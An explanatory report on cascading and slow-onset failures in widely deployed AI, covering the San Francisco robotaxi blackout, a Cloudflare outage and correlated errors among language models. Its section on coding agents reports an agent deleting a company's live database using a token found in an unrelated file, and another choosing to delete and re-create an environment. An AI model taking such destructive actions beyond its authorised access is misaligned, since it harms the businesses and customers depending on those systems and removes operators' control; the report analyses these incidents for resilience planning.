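# Cascading and Slow-Onset Failures in Widely Deployed AI Systems, and How to Plan for Them

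## What are cascading and slow-onset failures?

A cascading failure causes further failures in connected systems. For example, a lorry breaks down at one junction, and the queue behind it blocks the next. A slow-onset failure builds up or persists without a clear moment when the system visibly breaks, like a pipe that drips inside a wall for months before anyone sees a stain. Its opposite is a sudden failure, which has a clear start and is noticed within minutes or hours.

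Both kinds of failure are much older than AI. They matter for AI because AI systems now do routine work in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance whose loss would seriously harm the public. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of the 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of responding financial firms were adopting AI at some level.

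Those figures measure how widely AI is used better than how much its users depend on it. Physicians mostly used AI for documentation and summaries, and only about half of the financial firms adopting AI had reached an advanced stage. Four of the five most common uses in finance were back-office work. But AI use is moving closer to important decisions. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports on a newer survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions.

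The same error also does more harm in some services than in others. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of American infrastructure, compares a model failure at a bank, which might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cut off power. It adds that power grids and communications networks increasingly rely on AI, which in turn relies on data centres that need electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure that starts in one of these systems can therefore spread to the others and back again.

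### Cascades and shared weaknesses

In a cascade, one failure causes another. When a transmission line fails, for example, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and fail in turn. In a common-mode failure, systems fail together because they share a weakness. A storm might bring down a power line and a telephone mast on the same night without either loss causing the other.

Engineers separate the two by asking what caused what. In the IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, a glossary entry for the drilling industry, the failures must have the same direct cause and must not be "consequences of each other". The American nuclear regulator drew a similar line in NRC's *Item C-13*. Its concern began with identical components that fail under nearly identical conditions, and later grew to include sequences of failures "due to a domino effect". (Standards bodies differ over the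 wording. For some, "common mode" strictly means that items fail in the same way and "common cause" that they fail for the same reason, but many engineers use the terms loosely for both.)

Cascades and shared weaknesses call for different protections. An operator can protect against a cascade by cutting the connection between systems or leaving enough slack for the next system to absorb the shock. Cutting connections does not protect against a shared weakness, because the resulting failures don't spread from one system to another. Spare equipment may not help either. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, notes in its definition of common-mode failures that the potential for them makes redundancy less effective.

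Suppose a hospital runs two AI systems to catch dangerous prescriptions, and each misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same prescription about once in 10,000. If both rest on the same underlying model and miss exactly the same prescriptions, the pair still misses one in 100, and the second system makes people more confident without catching anything more. Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between. Researchers call errors correlated when different systems make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would predict.

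One incident can involve both common-mode and cascading failure. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, cited the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as evidence that trouble in one infrastructure affects others, directly and indirectly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, apply the idea to AI. They warn that shared software, common models and reused data can link services in ways that a map of physical connections would not show. A faulty update to a widely used model could therefore cause a common-mode failure in ten organisations and then a separate cascade from each.

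### Speed and spread

How quickly a failure becomes apparent is separate from how many systems it reaches. All four combinations of speed and reach occur, so a cascade can be slow and a slow-onset failure can spread widely. In the table below, the robotaxi and Claude cases are real and the other two are invented.

| | Stays within one system | Reaches many systems or services |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A clinic's AI booking tool crashes, and receptionists take bookings by telephone. | Driverless taxis stop in San Francisco's streets and hold up other traffic. |
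| Slow-onset | Faults lower the quality of answers from Claude, the AI model of the company Anthropic, for weeks. | Hospitals in several regions buy the same triage model, which underrates the same group of patients for years. |

The triage example is a common-mode failure, but a slow failure can cascade too. An AI system that transcribes consultations might leave an allergy out of a patient's record. A pharmacy, then an insurer, then another hospital might copy the record. The error spreads without any system going down, and each copy makes it seem more likely that the patient doesn't have the allergy.

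A failure can also move from one cell of the table to another. A model that slightly underestimates evening electricity demand does little visible harm while the grid has power to spare. But on the coldest night of the year the reserve runs out, and a fault that has been present for months causes a sudden, widespread blackout. Investigators who only examine events from the blackout onward will miss most of the failure's history.

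### From onset to recovery

Any such failure passes through four phases. Onset is when the system starts to go wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Detection is when someone able to act recognises the failure, and the time between onset and detection is the detection lag. The lag continues if a customer notices something odd but has nobody to tell.

Containment means stopping a failure from spreading or doing more harm before its cause is fixed. An operator might use a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version known to work, or a fallback, which provides the service another way when the AI system is unavailable or untrusted. A company can also prepare for containment in advance with a canary release, which gives a change to a small share of users first so that faults show up before everyone is affected. Recovery, the last phase, includes restoring normal service and repairing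 the harm already done, which can take far longer.

Harm accumulates from onset until containment. For a service that makes many similar decisions, a rough measure of it is

wrong decisions = decisions per day × share that are wrong × days from onset to containment.

A hypothetical service makes 100,000 decisions a day, evenly around the clock. If it breaks completely for one hour, every decision in that hour is wrong, which gives 100,000 ÷ 24, or about 4,200 wrong decisions. If a subtle fault instead makes only 0.5% of decisions wrong but lasts for 300 days, the service makes 500 wrong decisions a day and 150,000 in all, about 36 times as many. The subtle fault has caused more wrong decisions than the complete breakdown by the end of its ninth day.

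The breakdown is also easier to clean up, because staff know to redo every decision from the bad hour. After the subtle fault, they have to find 150,000 wrong decisions among 30 million, and some of the people affected will have moved, died or given up on an appeal.

This calculation counts every wrong decision as equally harmful, so it can understate the harm from either a sudden or a slow fault. Four thousand errors in one hour may overwhelm a hospital that could absorb 500 a day, and repeated small errors can fall on the same people each time. The calculation still shows that severity at any one moment is a poor guide to total harm, and that for a slow fault the detection lag matters at least as much as the error rate. If someone had caught the 0.5% fault after 30 days, it would have produced 15,000 wrong decisions instead of 150,000.

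### Perrow and the normal accident

Much of the thinking about such failures goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published *Normal Accidents* in 1984 after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow's argument, later condensed in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Designers therefore add alarms, buffers and spare parts. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact in a way no designer foresaw and get past all these safeguards.

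Two properties make a system prone to this. One is complexity, which for Perrow depended more on how the parts interact than on how many there are. In a complex system, components serve several purposes, feedback loops connect them, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle has no unexpected effect on the far end.

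The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must follow a fixed order with little slack and no time to pause, so one failure quickly sets off the next. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's note on the book, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started. Many health care organisations are complex, but by that test only hospitals are tightly coupled.

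A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, but the two properties can occur separately. Perrow classed a dam as linear but tightly coupled, because engineers can understand a failing part and still be unable to isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators would have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the reactor core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not taken a fresh look at the problem.

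Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, though he thought them rare. Most accidents are preventable component failures, and Perrow counted even Chernobyl, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among them. This limits how far the theory applies to AI, because many AI failures will have mundane, avoidable causes that should not be blamed on complexity.

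A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep hazardous systems safe. Perrow cited the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found High Reliability Theory inadequate. Sagan also argued that backup systems and safety devices can cause harm. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, or else shrink them or redesign them with simpler interactions and more slack.

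The theory explains cascades better than slow failures. Slack, which Perrow recommended, stops one failure from setting off another, but it can also hide a fault by absorbing its effects. A clerk who quietly corrects a model's mistakes each morning keeps the service running and may keep everyone else from learning that the model is getting worse. Organisations that build in slack therefore need a way to see how much of it they are using.

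### What AI adds

Perrow's entry, published in 2001, already listed software failures among the newer candidates for normal accidents. AI changes the problem further, partly because its mistakes are often harder to notice. Conventional software often fails with an error message or a crash, while a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones.

Thapa and colleagues describe how this might happen on an electricity grid. A transmission operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired engineer, short of time, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. This is an example of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Other tools then reuse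 the same bad information, which delays containment. This hypothetical scenario depends on an attacker, but an innocent error in a manual could spread in much the same way.

AI also gives organisations a new shared weakness, because many of them rely on the same model or on models built alike, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside suppliers, and 76% used models from OpenAI. One company's mistake could therefore reach most of the sample on the same day, although the firms using OpenAI's models would not necessarily all stop if its service did, since many firms use several suppliers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that if essential institutions depend on shared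 models, their failures may become correlated instead of staying isolated.

An AI system can also act on its own output, or pass it to another machine, before a person has read it. This speed tightens what Perrow calls coupling, because it removes the pause in which someone might have stepped in. The Cambridge researchers see this happening in financial firms' software teams, where AI produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. Pendleton and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI displaces workers, which leaves people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. The extreme case is loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system.

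Speed also makes recovery harder, unless someone keeps good records. American electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that few of them could work out afterwards what information a system had used, what it had done with it and why. Such a utility could switch off a faulty system within minutes and still not know which of the system's past decisions to undo.

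## How does trouble in one AI system spread to other services?

Trouble in an AI system reaches other services by four main routes, and one incident can involve several of them:

- Overload passes to a backup. When an AI system can't handle a case, it may pass it to people or to another system, which can then receive more work than it can do.
- Services depend on the same supplier. If a cloud company or model provider fails, customers with no alternative fail too.
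- Another system reuses a wrong output, as when a pharmacy copies a patient record that an AI tool got wrong.
- A machine gets in the way. A driverless car that stops working still takes up a lane.

Overload and obstruction both played a part in the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, which the city later examined at a public hearing.

### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began with a fire at a substation belonging to the electricity company PG&E. Fortune reported that 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the company's customers in the city, lost power. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police had to direct traffic.

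Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's own account of that day, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but occasionally send a request to remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. With so many signals dark at once, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped while they waited, some in the middle of junctions, and added to the jams.

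The stopped cars then held up the emergency services. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the evidence from the hearing on 2 March 2026, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City staff could not easily get the cars moved because Waymo's telephone line for first responders was overloaded too. City dispatchers called the line 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders moved at least two of these. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

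Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, while San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. SFCTA's number probably counts stops rather than cars, since the fleet numbered only in the hundreds and one car could have stopped several times. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported the underlying data as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is roughly one long stoppage for every four or five successful crossings, though a car that waited and then crossed may appear in both counts.

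Waymo stressed that the blackout itself was the main cause of the gridlock. That is plausible, because human drivers also had to cross hundreds of junctions without signals. But the company apologised at the hearing, and one of its managers said it "did not perform well" in answering requests for help.

Outsiders still can't check how far short Waymo's staffing fell. In January, Waymo declined to give state regulators a count of stalled cars or a blackout timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. In March, it again withheld how long its cars had obstructed traffic and how many cars it had for each remote operator.

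### How a backlog builds

Invented numbers show how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose 80 requests a minute reach staff who can clear 50. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so

requests waiting after one hour = (80 − 50) × 60 = 1,800

wait for a new request = 1,800 ÷ 50 = 36 minutes.

After ten minutes the queue would have been only 300 requests long, with a six-minute wait, which is why the timing of a shutdown matters. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the driving software had failed.

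A queue also outlasts the surge that caused it. If requests fall to 10 a minute after the first hour, staff shorten the queue by 40 requests a minute and need another 45 minutes to clear it.

Before the blackout, the same staff would have looked more than sufficient. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each needing help about once every 400 minutes, would make an average of 10 requests a minute. If the cars need help independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and staff who can clear 50 a minute will almost never fall behind. In a blackout, however, the cars all meet dark traffic signals during the same hour. If each car asks for help just once every 50 minutes, the fleet will make 80 requests a minute, more than the staff can clear. A human backup sized for independent faults therefore fails when every vehicle needs it at once.

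Waymo's explanation fits this pattern. The company introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked during smaller outages.

The calculation simplifies what happens on a real road. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but it may also trap other cars that then need help. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival could therefore spend time on a car that can't move until they have helped another much further down the queue. Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue might have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain.

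Waymo could have hired more staff or reduced the number of requests. In the invented example, 20% more staff would still leave 1,200 requests waiting after an hour, while cutting requests by 40%, to 48 a minute, would prevent a queue from forming. Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It told the hearing that it can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking staff. This reduces the load on staff but removes a human check during an emergency, when road conditions are least familiar.

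### When a shared supplier fails

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, a large part of it failed for about three hours. In its postmortem, the company traced the failure to a file that feeds an AI model (Cloudflare, 2025).

The model estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). It uses a list of traits, called features, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. Cloudflare sends each new list to its whole network quickly because attackers keep changing their methods.

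At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed who could see certain tables in the database. The query began to return duplicate rows, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than the 200 that the software could accept. The software that routes traffic crashed when it loaded the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

An ordinary database change spoiled the model's input, and a conventional program handled the oversized file badly. The model itself made no mistake. AI matters here mainly because traffic passed through the model, so a fault in its input data could stop everything behind it.

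An automated test flagged the trouble at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They had been updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also happened to go down, making an attack seem even more likely. Engineers restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

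Some customers on an older version of the routing software saw no error pages, but the system gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, because their blocking rules, though working as designed, reused the system's wrong output.

Overload also delayed the recovery. Once the good file was in place, so many customers tried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, and retried when they failed, that it became hard to reach for about another 50 minutes.

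ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet outages, listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected by a fault at Cloudflare on 18 November. A business might pay both of these competing model providers so that it can switch if one fails, but the same fault, which neither provider controlled, affected both.

Cloud companies are another shared dependency. A 15-hour outage at Amazon Web Services took ChatGPT offline in October 2025, according to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

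Customers who switch providers during a failure can also overload the provider they switch to. If one provider handles 60% of all requests and a second handles 30%, the second would receive three times its usual load if the first failed and all its customers switched at once. Testing the switch when traffic is light doesn't show whether it would work under that load. Even if the switch restores service, the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

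### Outages caused by coding agents

AI coding agents can write software, and they can also change or delete the systems a business runs on. In April 2026, one agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held live data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Customers then arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and the firms spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records and emails.

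Railway, the infrastructure provider, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion took effect at once. A user who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay.

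Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the website did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. The agent's action was the immediate cause, but the token and the lack of a delay allowed a mistake in a test environment to affect the rental counters.

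A dispute over an Amazon outage shows how hard it can be to say that AI caused a failure. In December 2025, an AWS tool that customers use to track their spending went down. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment".

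Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

These explanations can both be true, because an agent can choose a destructive step and badly set permissions can let it carry that step out. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's staff gave AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers in this case did not need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help whichever explanation is right.

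### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages in November 2026 tested how well the public could tell AI failures from other failures. The table draws on an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), and on *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
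| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot failed in many countries. | A bug from the summer, which regional safeguards failed to contain |
| 13 November | Workday | Business software failed for over 10,000 companies. | An unintended link between a disaster-recovery system and live databases |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights stopped across the United States for over four hours. | A faulty router installation |
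| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots could not get final aircraft weights. | A companywide system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers could not log in or move money. | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services failed. | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network went down. | Maintenance, which officials linked to a security patch |

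Suspicion fell on AI early. Tangermann (2026), in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*, reported that Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of Homeland Security, had blamed it on television. Mullin's source was "one guy in the tech industry", who had said that AI was running too fast for older software. Microsoft and the FAA denied that AI had caused their outages. The government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers were behind them. (Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate event.)

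The FAA's outage shows how long a reliable explanation can take. A week after flights stopped, officials could not say whether the router was faulty, someone had tampered with it or a technician had made a mistake. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a detailed account on 1 December, 18 days after the event. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a router on a flawed fibre-optic line. Messages then flooded a backup copper line and spread through the network, making radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither explanation involves AI, but the backup spread the problem, as it did in San Francisco's backlog.

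AI may still have contributed indirectly. It has become good at finding old flaws in widely used software, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers exploit them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI tools were finding flaws so fast that the company had to deploy fixes "instantaneously", without the careful testing of the past (Barmann, 2026, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*). Companies also now often install patches midweek instead of at weekends, when fewer people are online.

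Delaying a security patch is also dangerous. Google has reported that attackers use language models to take apart security patches and work out which flaws they fix. Publishing a patch can therefore help attackers find systems that have not yet installed it. A canary release would catch some bad patches but would leave other users exposed for longer.

To blame an outage on this process, an investigator would need to show that AI found the flaw, that the organisation patched it in a hurry, and that the patch caused the outage. The NSA case comes closest to meeting these conditions. Toropin and Tucker (2026) reported in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the agency spoke only of "routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after patches to PHP, a programming language used by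 many websites.

AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP the month before. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who confirmed the PHP explanation, but reports that nobody yet knew whether AI or a person had found the patched flaw. There is therefore good evidence that the patch led to the NSA outage, while AI's role in prompting the patch is likely but unconfirmed.

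The evidence that hurried patching caused the other outages is weaker. Barmann saw that pattern in most of them, but Microsoft had not said what its summer fix was for, and Apple described its own only as an internal update. A rush in November is also not needed to explain a bug that had lain dormant since summer. Hurried patching will probably cause more outages, but the companies have not disclosed enough to blame it for the whole cluster.

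### Power, water and telecoms

AI and the utilities that supply it depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues compare the utilities' growing use of AI with their move in the 1990s to connect their systems to the internet, which exposed them to cyberattacks they are still struggling to contain. They argue for building in resilience now, because changing course will cost far more once utilities have organised their work around AI.

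When two services depend on each other, each can delay the other's recovery, so a short failure can become a long one. Suppose a power company forecasts demand with a model that runs in a data centre on its own grid. A blackout cuts off the data centre, or the phone network that connects the company to it, and the company loses its forecasts just as engineers need them to decide how much of the grid to switch back on. Restoring the power then takes longer, which keeps the model offline longer. A generator can keep the data centre running, but it can't power a phone mast whose batteries have run out. The same problem can arise with water if a data centre needs it for cooling and the water company needs the data centre to run its pumps.

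A power failure in San Francisco stopped the city's robotaxis, and at least one of them then obstructed the firefighters who were dealing with the cause of the failure. This was nearly a feedback loop, because obstructing the firefighters could have prolonged the outage.

Smith pointed out that if the blackout had also cut wireless service, the cars could have received no remote help unless Waymo had another way to reach them. An earthquake could easily cut both power and wireless service. Koopman also raised that possibility, and warned of thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Waymo's new method of telling its fleet about an outage would help in such a disaster only if the message reached the cars before the network failed, or if the cars could detect the outage themselves.

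## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Different AI systems often make the same mistakes, and more often than chance would predict. This matters to any organisation that uses a second AI model to check the first, or to take over when the first can't be trusted, because the second model only helps with cases that it gets right and the first gets wrong.

### How much a second system helps

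In the earlier hospital example, two systems each missed one dangerous prescription in 100, and their errors could be anything from independent to identical. A correlation, written ρ, shows where a real pair falls between these extremes. It is 0 when errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they coincide completely. If each system fails on a share p of cases, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

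The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.3,

P(both fail) = 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307,

or about 0.31% of cases. That is some 31 times as often as with independent systems.

| Correlation | Both systems fail | Compared with independent systems | First system's errors that the second catches |
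|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | the same | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times as often | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 times as often | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 60 times as often | 40% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times as often | none |

If the errors of two AI systems have a correlation of 0.3, the second system is still worth having because it catches most of the first one's errors. But an operator who assumed the errors were independent would expect it to catch nearly all of them.

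### Why models resemble one another

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) separates two risks of algorithmic monoculture. The first is that many organisations may depend on one model, so a single fault reaches them all. The second is that they may use different models that fail in the same way because their developers used similar data or designs. Changing supplier removes the first risk but not necessarily the second.

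Models from rival companies have a lot in common. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists overlapping training data, nearly identical designs and similar methods of refining a model after its initial training. Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a method called distillation, which can pass on flaws as well as skills. Some products from different companies are also built on the same base model.

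### Measurements of shared errors

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022 that recognised spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. It compared three companies' systems on each of 11 datasets. On one set of speech recordings, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on the same recording 2.7% of the time. They did so 12.9% of the time, nearly five times as often. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than would be expected by chance.

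Improving a system did little for the people whom every system failed. As Toups told Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), "users who need the most support get the least". When Amazon's sentiment system improved between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 303 errors on one dataset, but none were cases that both rivals had also got wrong. Across all the improvements, such cases made up 27% of the errors available to fix but an average of only 10% of the corrections.

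*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

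When two related versions of Meta's Llama were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so over 99% of the time. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two to seven percentage points, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

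Kim and colleagues measured whether models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this separately from whether models fail on the same question. Two different wrong answers alert a user that something is wrong, while two identical ones look like confirmation. Users may not be able to detect a shared error from the models' confidence either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the test covered only 46 science questions.

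In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

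Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models underestimate how often all the models fail together. An estimate based on every pairwise correlation predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems. For example, three models might each get two of four questions wrong, with each pair having exactly one wrong question in common. If that question is different for each pair, the three models never all fail on the same question. If it is the same for every pair, they all fail on a quarter of the test, even though the pairwise correlations are unchanged.

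Adding more models therefore brings less protection than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of 1,000 items and found an average error correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, 100 such judges would be worth about 2.5 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

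A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

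Software engineers have long tried to improve reliability by writing several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. AI makes the extra versions easy to produce, but it doesn't make their failures independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) found that a vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and found that failures clustered in a few recurring kinds of bug.

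People make correlated errors too, so replacing one of the models with a person doesn't guarantee independence. Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists' results on skin images were more alike than those of three AI models. Forecasting gives the opposite picture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. (These correlations describe the size and direction of errors, so they don't fit the formula for two systems that simply succeed or fail.)

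### Do stronger models err more alike?

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

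Expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

Goel and colleagues found that this similarity also biases AI judges. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

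Different models may seem to make the same mistakes partly because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that two models never miss them, and each model independently misses 20% of the rest. Each model then has an overall error rate of 10%, so we would expect both to fail on 1% of questions by chance. They both fail on 2%, which gives a correlation of about 0.11 even though the models share no hidden flaw.

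In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for question difficulty in data similar to Kim and colleagues'. The excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. But researchers have to infer difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, shared errors made the questions look hard, and the correlation vanished. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method hid their similarity. Goel and colleagues had found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

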